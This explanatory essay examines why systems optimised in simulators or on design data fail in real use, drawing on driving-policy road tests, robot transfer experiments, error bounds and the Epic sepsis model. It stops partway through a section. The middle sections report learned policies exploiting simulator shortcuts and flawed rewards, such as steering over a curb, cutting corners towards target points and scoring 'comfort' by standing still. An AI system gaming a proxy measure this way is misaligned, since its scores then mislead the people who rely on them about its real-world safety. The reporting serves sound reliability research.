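# Why systems optimised in simulation or the laboratory can fail in real use

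## The argument and its terms

Design-stage optimisation means adjusting a system to score well on data or simulations available before anyone uses it. Developers of driverless cars, robots and medical software rely on it because real-world trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A system that scores very well at this stage can still fail in its context of integration, meaning the people, machines, rules and physical conditions it has to work with. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) gives a short argument for why this happens. Roboticists had been debating the same problem since the early 1990s.

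A road test illustrates most parts of the argument. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a full-size passenger car. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to increase it. This training produces a policy, a rule that turns a system's observations into actions. In most versions, the policy received a small picture from one front camera, a copy of the picture with road, markings and obstacles labelled, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command such as "turn left". It set the angle of the steering wheel, while a separate controller held the speed constant. Each policy learned from roughly 100 million simulated frames, equivalent to about 115 days of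 driving. Only the network that labelled the pictures was trained partly on images of real streets.

The team then tried ten versions on a real car, with a safety driver, over nine routes totalling about 2.5 km, at 15 to 30 km/h. In more than 400 drives, they recorded the share of the distance the car drove without human intervention. The real streets had moving cars and pedestrians, which the simulated towns lacked, so the researchers expected interventions and told the driver to take over whenever a situation looked risky. Under these conditions, the better versions drove much of the distance on their own.

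The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Osiński and colleagues used domain randomisation to make their driving policies less sensitive to this gap, training them across many simulators whose parameters vary at random. They varied the weather, the picture quality, and the noise, brightness and blur of the camera image. The policy trained with the least randomisation drove worst of the ten they tested.

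The team found two faults with different causes when it moved its driving policies from simulation to the street. It first used CARLA's own maps, which had only double-line road markings, and the resulting policies did not respond to single lines in real footage. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases in the design data and the mix met in use, and new maps with single lines fixed it. The other fault was in the reward, which favoured following straight lines between checkpoints. On one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line ran over a curb, and the team noticed only when the real car headed over the curb too. In this case the simulator had accurately predicted the car's behaviour, but the reward had favoured the wrong behaviour.

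### The argument of 2021

*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* is mainly about who should decide what counts as safe, and simulation takes up one sentence of it. The relevant passage stands in section 4.4, on optimisation. Rearranged as an argument, it comes to four premises:

1. Data from a design or laboratory environment cannot fully capture the context of integration.
2. Interactions with other systems and with people matter a great deal, and AI research undervalues them.
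3. An over-specified simulation may backfire, because the optimiser can fit the system to features that real use does not share.
4. Errors therefore remain after design, and developers have to deal with them in use, through feedback control, failsafe procedures, organisational measures and a culture of safety.

The order of the list is a reconstruction. Dobbe and colleagues describe three challenges. They give over-specified simulation, which they call "now popular" for autonomous vehicles, as an example of neglected interactions. They say that builders of safety-critical systems already use feedback control and failsafes to deal with incomplete data. The remaining challenge, which the list omits, is that missing validation and safeguards can lead to failures and unequal harm, especially for groups under-represented in the data.

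The premise about data is stronger than the one about simulation because it is unconditional. The premise about simulation is that problems arise if the optimiser overfits, meaning that it fits features of the training data or simulator that do not hold where the system is used. The passage contains no measurements for either premise, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

Dobbe and colleagues use "context of integration" broadly, to include the positions of the people affected, the system's effects on social behaviour and its fit with existing law. A simulator with perfect physics and images would still omit much of this. The CARLA policies were trained to follow only one traffic rule, which was to keep to their own lane.

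### A weak and a strong reading

"Cannot fully capture" could mean only that no finite data set is complete. On this weak reading the claim is close to a truism, and one feature that appears in use but not in the design data, such as the single-line markings, is enough to establish it. But incompleteness alone is no reason for alarm, since people find their way with street maps that leave things out.

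The strong reading holds that information missing from the design data often matters for safety, and that more design data will not fill the gap. Supporting the word "often" requires counting failures against exposure, such as distance driven or patients treated, and tracing them to something the design data lacked. A collection of striking accidents cannot show how frequent such failures are, because it leaves out the total exposure. The claim about more data needs either evidence that the failure rate levels off above what people will tolerate even as the design data grow, or an explanation of why the missing information cannot exist before use. For instance, other drivers may change their habits only after the new cars arrive.

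The road markings are some evidence against the strong reading, because the team found the omission and corrected it with more design data. A defender can reply that the team found it only by looking at real streets, and that designers can add only what somebody has noticed is missing. A critic can answer that footage is also design data, and that it can be collected without putting anyone at risk. The two sides then disagree about whether the dangerous omissions show up in recordings or only when the system is in use.

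The last premise, about handling errors in use, relies on the strong reading. If only the weak reading holds, the remaining errors might be too rare or too mild to justify expensive safeguards. Still, developers need not prove the strong reading before installing a failsafe if a failure could kill someone and they cannot rule it out.

### The reality gap in robotics

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks took something like the strong position about robots. He called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well in simulation would fail completely on real machines, because real sensors and motors behave differently from simulated ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey quoted this warning in *Noise and the reality gap* (1995) and tested it experimentally.

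The researchers used the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot less than 6 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They measured its sensors and motors, built a simulator from the measurements, and used an evolutionary algorithm to produce neural networks that either avoided obstacles or sought a lamp. They ran the algorithm five times for each task at each of three levels of simulated noise: none, the level measured on the robot, and double that level. Then they loaded the networks onto the robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of ten.

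| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance, mean match | Light seeking, mean match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and the runs few, but results on both tasks were better with realistic noise. One network from the noise-free simulator circled its arena by always turning exactly ninety degrees. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot ran into things. Jakobi and colleagues concluded that simulation could work for simple cases but would quickly become less feasible as the robot's interaction with its surroundings grew more complex. They also reported that another group, whose simulated Khepera controllers had transferred badly, obtained robust ones by continuing the evolution for a few generations on the real robot. So by 1995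 researchers had two remedies, a more faithful simulator and further adjustment on the real robot.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that these early discussions ran together. The reality gap is a difference between environments. For its dynamic part, they take the situations and actions that occur in reality and average the divergence between the simulator's prediction of the next state and what really follows; a similar average covers the sensors. The performance gap concerns one policy π:

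G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here J is the policy's expected total reward in each environment, with later rewards counting for less. A policy that is robust to the differences between the environments can have a small performance gap even when the reality gap is large. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore hold that exact replication of the real world is neither practically achievable nor necessary for transfer. They accept the weak reading but deny that the strong one follows from it.

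However, a small performance gap does not prove that a system is safe. On the bend with the misplaced line, a car would earn the same reward for crossing the curb on the street as it does in the simulator, even though it should not cross the curb in either.

### Verification, validation and the operational design domain

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its real use requires. If the reward counts as the specification, the policy that crossed the curb passes verification but fails validation.

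In the usual mnemonic, verification means checking whether the team built the system right, and validation means checking whether it built the right system. Dobbe and colleagues swap these definitions, pairing verification with "was the right system built" and validation with "was the system built right". Their fuller questions mostly follow normal usage. Verification covers whether the system meets its specifications, and validation covers how it performs in its empirical context and whether it behaves safely among other systems and people. The exception is that they put the needs of prospective users under verification, where most engineers would expect them under validation. The swap does not affect the argument, which is about checks that cannot be completed with design data alone.

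A specification also has to state the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For an automated vehicle, these conditions are called the operational design domain, and they include the roads, weather and speeds its developers designed it for. A company might restrict its cars to mapped streets in one district, below a certain speed and only when there is no snow.

Such a restriction is the most practical answer to the premise about incomplete data, because developers then need to capture only the domain. How far it helps depends on what varies inside the boundary. A list of streets and speeds gives little information about what pedestrians there will do, and the 2019 test ran on short, slow, preselected routes and still needed a safety driver for the traffic. The vehicle can also leave its domain during a trip, when rain sets in or roadworks close a lane. It then has to recognise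 this and reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it should end up in when it cannot continue.

### Three uses of a simulator

How accurate a simulator must be depends on whether developers are using it to train a policy, choose between designs or test a finished system. For training, a crude simulator may be enough if the policy learns behaviour that works in reality. For choosing between designs, the simulator must rank them in the right order. A final safety test requires more accuracy, because the simulator must then give roughly correct failure rates, including those for rare events.

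Osiński and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to train policies that drove a real car. Among the policies that drove decently, however, simulated scores were a poor predictor of real ones. Training in simulation can also fail. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), most simulator-trained driving policies depend on inputs that no real vehicle has, such as a flawless overhead map, and on commands calibrated to the simulated car. They therefore fail when deployed directly, even after good results in simulation. The paper proposes adding components that adapt the policy to the vehicle, without any real-world training. If that works widely, it will count against the strong reading.

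The design that performs best can depend on the test. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares three steering policies at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software. One learned by imitating recorded human driving, and the other two practised in simulators built from such recordings. On unseen recordings, the imitating policy had the lowest error, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. In closed-loop tests, where a policy's actions change what it observes next, it settled into its lane in only 5 of 24 trials, while the other two did so in all 24.

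Goff and colleagues ran the closed-loop trials in MetaDrive, a simulator not used in training, and then released the two successful policies to 500 drivers. The published road figures give the share of time and distance for which drivers kept the system on. They are evidence that the system is useful, but do not establish whether it is safe.

Some developers now use one simulator for several purposes. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a generative model from the carmaker XPeng that produces the views of seven car cameras in response to a policy's actions. XPeng uses it for training, closed-loop evaluation and regression testing, which checks whether a new version of the policy has fixed a known failure. Reviewers found that it reproduced the target failures more faithfully than the previous version of the simulator in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4% and less faithfully in 3.6%. These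 figures compare two simulators and give no absolute success rate. From road testing, the team reports only that its testers saw qualitative improvements. Using the same simulator for training and testing is efficient, but it removes a safeguard that comma.ai's separate test simulator provided. A policy that has come to depend on an error in the simulator will pass any test that contains the same error.

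## Why design data leave behaviour in use undetermined

Testing on recorded data can miss problems, much as testing in the training simulator can, even when every record is accurate. Developers usually hold back part of their data, train on the rest and report the error rate on the held-back part. This catches a system that has memorised its training cases. But the held-back cases come from the same hospitals, streets or simulators as the training cases, so the score measures performance in those settings. Performance in use also depends on how much the mix of cases changes, and an inequality from probability theory gives an upper limit on the effect of that change.

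### A bound on the error in use

Write P for the distribution of cases in the design data and Q for the distribution in use, where a case includes both what the system observes and the correct answer. The loss ℓ gives each case a number from 0 (no error) to 1 (the worst error). The risk R is the average loss, so for a system that is simply right or wrong it equals the error rate. Then

R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q)

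The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of cases. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cases in common. If snow scenes make up 1% of the design data and 6% of the cases in use, and the two otherwise match, the distance is 0.05.

The proof is short. The difference between the two risks is a sum over all cases z:

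R_Q − R_P = Σ [Q(z) − P(z)] ℓ(z)

Cases that are rarer in use than in the design data cannot increase this sum. Each case that is more common in use adds at most Q(z) − P(z), because the loss never exceeds 1, and these differences add up to the total variation distance. The risk reaches the bound when the system fails on every case that is more common in use and makes no errors elsewhere.

Suppose a system makes errors on 1% of familiar cases. In use, 98% of cases are familiar, and the other 2% are of a novel kind that the design data lack. The system gets 60% of the novel cases wrong. Its error rate in use is

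0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60% = 0.98% + 1.20% = 2.18%

This error rate is more than twice the test score, and the novel cases account for 55% of the errors. The test set contains none of them, so the test score remains 1%, and adding more familiar cases only makes that estimate more precise. The total variation distance is 0.02, so the bound on the error rate in use is 3%. Depending on how the system handles the novel cases, the actual rate could be anywhere from 0.98% to 2.98%.

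Nobody can calculate the bound from design data alone, because the distance depends on Q and the design data are a sample of P. A company could have the same data whether the distance in the setting where it releases its product is 0 or close to 1.

Engineers can use observations from the place of use, even without the correct answers, to check whether use cases differ from design cases. They train a second program to tell the two apart and test it on fresh examples, half from each source. If it is right 60% of the time, the distance between the two sources is at least 0.2 (twice the accuracy, minus one), apart from sampling error. If it does no better than chance, the distance could still be large, because a better program might tell them apart. This check also cannot show whether the correct answer to a familiar-looking case has changed.

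The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Pictures from the CARLA simulator and from a street camera differ in almost every detail, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the bound rules out no error rate. Yet the CARLA road test showed that a policy can transfer despite such differences. Transfer depends on whether the differences affect the policy's output, which in turn depends on the features it has learned to use.

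### Equal scores, different behaviour

Design data often do not determine which features a system learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the design setting. The paper identifies underspecification as a key reason for poor performance in use, because developers often treat such models as equivalent based on their test scores.

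They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns: β, the number of people an infectious person infects per day at the start, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Infections at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 1.2 and D = 1, so both pairs fit the early counts. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case, and only about 1.5% in the second. More accurate counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to choose between the two pairs, but a few measurements of how long patients stay infectious would be enough.

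Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, and training usually starts from random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the copies recognised about 76% of the pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated pictures, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Developers who saw only the standard scores would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

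The same thing happened with networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Copies that performed almost identically on camera types in the training data differed more on a type that was not. If a clinic switched to a new type of camera, the quality of its screening could therefore depend partly on the random seed used in training.

The bound limits how badly a model can perform under a given shift. Underspecification means that several models can score equally well in testing, and developers cannot tell from the scores which of them will come close to that limit. Choosing the highest-scoring model does not help if the remaining differences are noise. Developers can run stress tests, trying each candidate under deliberately changed conditions and keeping those that still perform well, but this only works for changes that somebody has anticipated. They can also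 run several copies side by side in use and treat disagreement as a warning, although copies trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

### The statistics of rare failures

Testing under the conditions of use removes the shift, but rare failures then require enormous samples. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with the same unknown probability p. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

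(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero. If the rate were above about 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

By the same arithmetic, a small sample from real use is enough to find common omissions. If a novel kind of case makes up 2% of use, a random sample of about 150 cases from use has a 95% chance of including at least one, but a million cases from the design setting might include none.

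Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this calculation to driverless cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% either way takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

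In *Exiting the Simulation*, a survey of driving simulation, Chakra (2022) quotes Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that demonstrating safety would take "hundreds of millions of miles", and in some scenarios hundreds of billions. Chakra gives this as one reason companies and academics have turned to simulation. A company can run billions of simulated miles, but each is a sample from the simulator, so 3/n limits only the failure rate in the simulator.

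Applying this result to real roads requires an allowance for how they differ from the test. If situations that make up a share q of real driving never occur in the test, and there is no separate evidence about them, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is about 3/n + q. To support a claim of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, q would have to be below about one mile in 100 million, however many miles the company tested. Miles driven on real roads have the same problem if the company collects them on easier streets or in better weather than its customers will meet.

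The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. A company that updates its software every month needs to justify counting the miles driven by earlier versions, since an update may introduce new failures.

Counting something more frequent than deaths reduces the mileage needed. At about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/n rule requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles. Injury rates are useful in themselves, but they support conclusions about death rates only if the two rise and fall together. A car with few minor collisions could still have a rare, lethal fault.

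*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses a fictional example to show how a substitute measure can go wrong. An American state drops its age limit for driving licences and grants them according to predicted accident risk. Accidents are rare, so the system's developers use speeding violations as a substitute. The training data also contain no drivers under 16, although the system has to assess them. As a result, the system works less well than its developers expected. A fictional example can't show how often this happens, but developers of medical software have run into a similar problem.

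### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

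In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis receives a higher score than one who does not, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

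In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the discrepancy to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing records, although hospitals and departments bill differently, and had dated onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the public health authorities and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

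A different mix of patients alone therefore cannot explain the fall from 0.76 or more to 0.63. The hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing of the predictions all changed together. In terms of the bound, part of the distance between P and Q was a difference in which answers counted as correct.

Michigan was not an exception. Researchers at Northwell Health reviewed 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools and found that the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, TechTarget reported in 2026.

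Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Some of the Michigan researchers then took part in a larger test, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model locally. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so the 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests was broadly right this time. The new version also did better than the old one at every site.

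Two other groups tested the second version with its scores hidden from clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. The hospital system had retrained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, covers three Tufts Medicine hospitals, using the standard version without local adjustment.

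| Model and hospitals | AUROC, one score per stay | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Version 2, adjusted locally, same four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Version 2, retrained locally, Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 11% |
| Version 2, not adjusted, Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 14.5% |

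The studies used different alert thresholds, so the percentages in the last column are only roughly comparable. The low percentages partly reflect how rare sepsis is. If a model flags a share s of the patients with sepsis and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and the sepsis rate is r, then the share of flagged patients who have sepsis is

s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

At Oregon Health & Science University, 6.4% of patients had sepsis. The model flagged 60% of them and wrongly flagged 12% of the patients without sepsis, which implies that about 26% of its alerts were correct. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% of patients had sepsis. If the model had flagged the same percentages of patients with and without sepsis there, about 8% of its alerts would have been correct. The actual figure was 20%, because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of the patients without sepsis. A hospital therefore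 cannot predict its own share of false alerts from another hospital's results.

A hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. Wong and colleagues found that the score on Epic's sepsis model needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Their figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, who made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients at each site. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for such patients.

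The mix of patients can change the result even within one hospital system. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 across all patients, 68% of whom went home from the emergency department, but 0.75 among those admitted from it. The overall AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. An order for a lactate test suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis. When they kept only predictions made before the first such order, the AUROC for the definition used in training fell to 0.75.

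Tuttle and colleagues changed only the scoring method. The usual method takes one score per stay, which was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. Nobody can choose scores this way in practice, because it requires knowing when sepsis will begin. When the team assessed the predictions hour by hour, as clinicians would receive them, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Dutta and colleagues found a much better AUROC of 0.84 when they judged individual predictions, but their model was trained locally and they used a different method, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

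None of these studies shows whether the second version saves lives. The results from the four health systems are also somewhat uncertain, because clinicians saw the alerts and may have ordered more tests and antibiotics in response, and those orders help define who counts as having sepsis.

### Whether larger and more varied data sets solve the problem

Developers can collect data from more hospitals or cities. The design data will then include more of the conditions found in use, and the distance in the bound will shrink. On this view, the failures above come from narrow data sets, and the remedy is to widen them.

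The sepsis model partly supports this objection. The first version did badly despite data from more than 400,000 encounters, because further records with the same billing labels contain the same error. The second version did better after Epic changed the labels and the method, and most of the hospitals in the table also used their own records. How much the local records contributed is hard to tell, because all four systems that Wong and colleagues studied had adjusted the model, so their study had no unadjusted version to compare. The unadjusted model at Tufts reached 0.86 per stay, within the range of the adjusted ones.

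In the image experiments, additional training data raised average performance without making the networks interchangeable. D'Amour and colleagues also tested larger networks that had first trained on about 300 million pictures. These recognised about 55% of the pixelated pictures, compared with 20% for the ResNet-50 copies, and their results on those pictures varied less from one network to another. On pictures with altered contrast, however, their results varied more than those of the ResNet-50 copies.

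How well recorded driving covers the unusual situations a car will meet depends partly on how many kinds there are. Suppose a car meets one unusual situation every 1,000 miles. If there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in a million miles, then 10 million miles of recordings will almost certainly contain them all. If there are a million kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles, the same recordings will contain about 1% of them, and the car will still meet an unrecorded kind roughly every 1,000 miles. It may handle many of these correctly despite never having seen them, but the recordings cannot show which ones.

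Developers can roughly estimate which case they are in. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation is of a new kind. This chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. With a million kinds, about 9,900 would appear exactly once in the 10 million miles, which correctly gives a new kind about every 1,000 miles. With 1,000 kinds, probably none would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. The rule requires a sample from real use, and somebody has to decide what counts as a different kind of situation.

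More data can therefore solve the problem when the conditions of use already exist and are not too varied to record. This is often true for a hospital with years of its own records, provided that the records contain the right answers. Data collected before deployment cannot capture conditions that arise only because people respond to the system.

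## How optimisation overfits a simulator

A simulator can generate situations that nobody has recorded, so it can fill some of the gaps in design data. But every simulator contains errors, and some policies score well because of them. When an optimiser compares many policies by their simulated scores, it tends to select ones whose scores are too high. A short proof shows that this happens even if each policy's simulated score is correct on average.

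### The simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias. They describe a simulator by a list of settings ξ, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. Nobody knows the true settings exactly, so they treat ξ as random, drawn from a range of plausible values. Write J(θ, ξ) for the expected total reward of policy θ in a simulator with settings ξ, and J(θ) for its average over all plausible settings. Developers cannot calculate J(θ) exactly, so they draw n simulators and use the average score:

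Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

For a policy picked in advance, this estimate is right on average, because its expected value is J(θ). The problem arises when developers use the same scores to choose the policy. The highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy θ:

max Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ)

Averaging both sides over the random draws gives E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ J(θ). This holds for every policy, including the one with the highest true average, so

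E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ max J

The bias is the left side minus the right side. It is zero only if the truly best policy scores highest, or ties for highest, whichever simulators the developers draw. If the chosen policy is worse than the best one, its score overstates its own performance by more than the bias. The result is older than robot learning. Hobbs and Hepenstal proved a version of it for linear programs in 1989.

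Suppose that every policy has a true value of 0, and that a simulator misjudges each one by +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance. With k policies, the highest score is +1 unless the simulator underrates all of them, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The expected highest score is therefore

(1 − 2⁻ᵏ) − 2⁻ᵏ = 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ

With one policy this is 0, so there is no bias. It rises to 0.5 with two policies and 0.998 with ten, although the winning policy's true value is still 0.

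The bias can also lead developers to pick the wrong policy. If they add an eleventh policy with a true value of 0.5, and the simulator estimates that value correctly, the optimiser selects it only if the simulator underestimates all ten of the others. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024. Errors are less independent in practice, because similar policies usually share the same error, but training a neural network can involve far more than ten candidates.

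Testing each policy in more simulators reduces the bias. If each of 100 simulators makes independent errors of +1 or −1, the error in a policy's average score has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the ten worthless policies then scores about 0.15 instead of 0.998. Muratore and colleagues prove more generally that the expected highest score never rises as the number of simulators grows.

They illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who wants to fly as low as possible but doesn't know whether the planet is Mars or Venus. The person can adjust only the spring. With 30 simulated draws of the planet, the best setting looked about 0.9 m better than any setting could really achieve on average.

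This assumes that the real system is one of the simulated family. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine. If every simulator in the family omits the same mechanism, their estimates of a policy's performance can all be wrong by the same amount, and averaging over more simulators won't reduce that error. Aljalbout and colleagues list several mechanisms that robot simulators often omit, including worn parts, temperature changes and the drop in a battery's voltage under load. For example, a robot that jumps well in simulation may lack the power to do so on a half-empty battery.

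### Shortcuts in driving simulators

Driving models have learned to depend on convenient features of CARLA, the simulator in the road test described earlier. CARLA marks the route with target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 m apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained two versions of TransFuser, a model that learns by imitating an expert program. One version received the target points, and the other received only commands such as "turn right". In towns not used in training, the version with target points completed 84% of the route on average, compared with 56% for the other.

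To find out why, the researchers forced the car out of its lane. The model planned a path straight towards the nearest target point, which brought the car back to the middle of the lane. The expert program had always driven through these points, so heading for them fitted the training data. But when the next point lay beyond a bend, the same rule made the car cut the corner and drive into the opposing lane.

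Jaeger and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the network to keep more information about where things were, and by adding training pictures from a camera shifted and turned at random. Together these changes cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometre. The improved model, TransFuser++, still receives the target points.

TransFuser learns by imitation, so its training does not maximise a simulated score. But researchers also optimise when they choose between models by benchmark results, and the bias applies to that choice. In the target-point experiment, the driving score (route completion with penalties for infractions) had a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 9 between training runs. On average, the best of three such runs would score about 7.6 points above the mean, partly through luck. Jaeger and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting averages over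 three training runs, each tested three times.

Much recent work uses Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes that each contain one dangerous situation. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the test environments also appear in training, so the benchmark resembles a driverless service restricted to known streets. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would drive on unfamiliar streets, though it may be informative about familiar ones.

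*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured how much models depend on familiar scenes, using 100 pairs of CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something the standard simulator lacks, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. TransFuser++'s success rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

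Some small changes caused complete failures. A model called PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it cannot fail to detect them. Its combined score at roadworks was 100 out of 100, but fell to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main sign. The four strongest models all drove into a wall across the road, in most cases one with a picture of a road printed on it. TransFuser++ failed this test even though it has a laser scanner that measures distance.

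Other changes did little harm. Combined scores fell by only 7.2% on average when the models had to slow down or stop for something with an altered appearance. The models also mostly ignored harmless additions such as people standing on the pavement. A rule-based program extended to handle the new scenes succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them were solvable. Every test took place in CARLA, so the results show how far the models rely on its standard scenes, but not how often they would fail on real streets.

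A benchmark's own software can also do some of the driving. Most models on Bench2Drive output a planned path, and a separate controller turns it into steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the standard controller often steers towards the target point instead of following the model's path, in some scenarios for more than half of all frames. They switched this off and retested two widely cited models, UniAD and VAD, on ten routes. For comparison, they tested a program that uses no sensor data, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the target point.

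| Driver | Standard controller | Controller follows the model's path |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – |

Much of UniAD's score therefore came from the controller, while VAD's did not. Ten routes are too few to rank the models reliably, but the near-tie with a program that cannot see still reflects poorly on the benchmark. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that the target points were usually about 5 m ahead of the car in the training data but roughly ten times farther away in the test. After they corrected this as well, VAD's score rose to 59.32 and UniAD's to 26.06. The benchmark had created a distribution shift within a single simulator and made one of the models look worse than it was.

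The benchmark's comfort score had a different fault in that it rewarded cars for standing still. It counted the one-second intervals in each trip that had no harsh movements, so every second a car stood still was scored as comfortable. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent stationary. Developers who optimised for it would get cars that stop and don't move again. Measuring comfort per metre driven instead reduced the correlation to 0.06.

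### Detailed against simple physics

A natural way to test Dobbe and colleagues' warning about over-specified simulation is to train the same robot with more and less detailed physics. In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022), Truong, Rudolph and colleagues did this with three four-legged robots, the A1, AlienGo and Spot, in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. The robots had to use a depth camera to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building.

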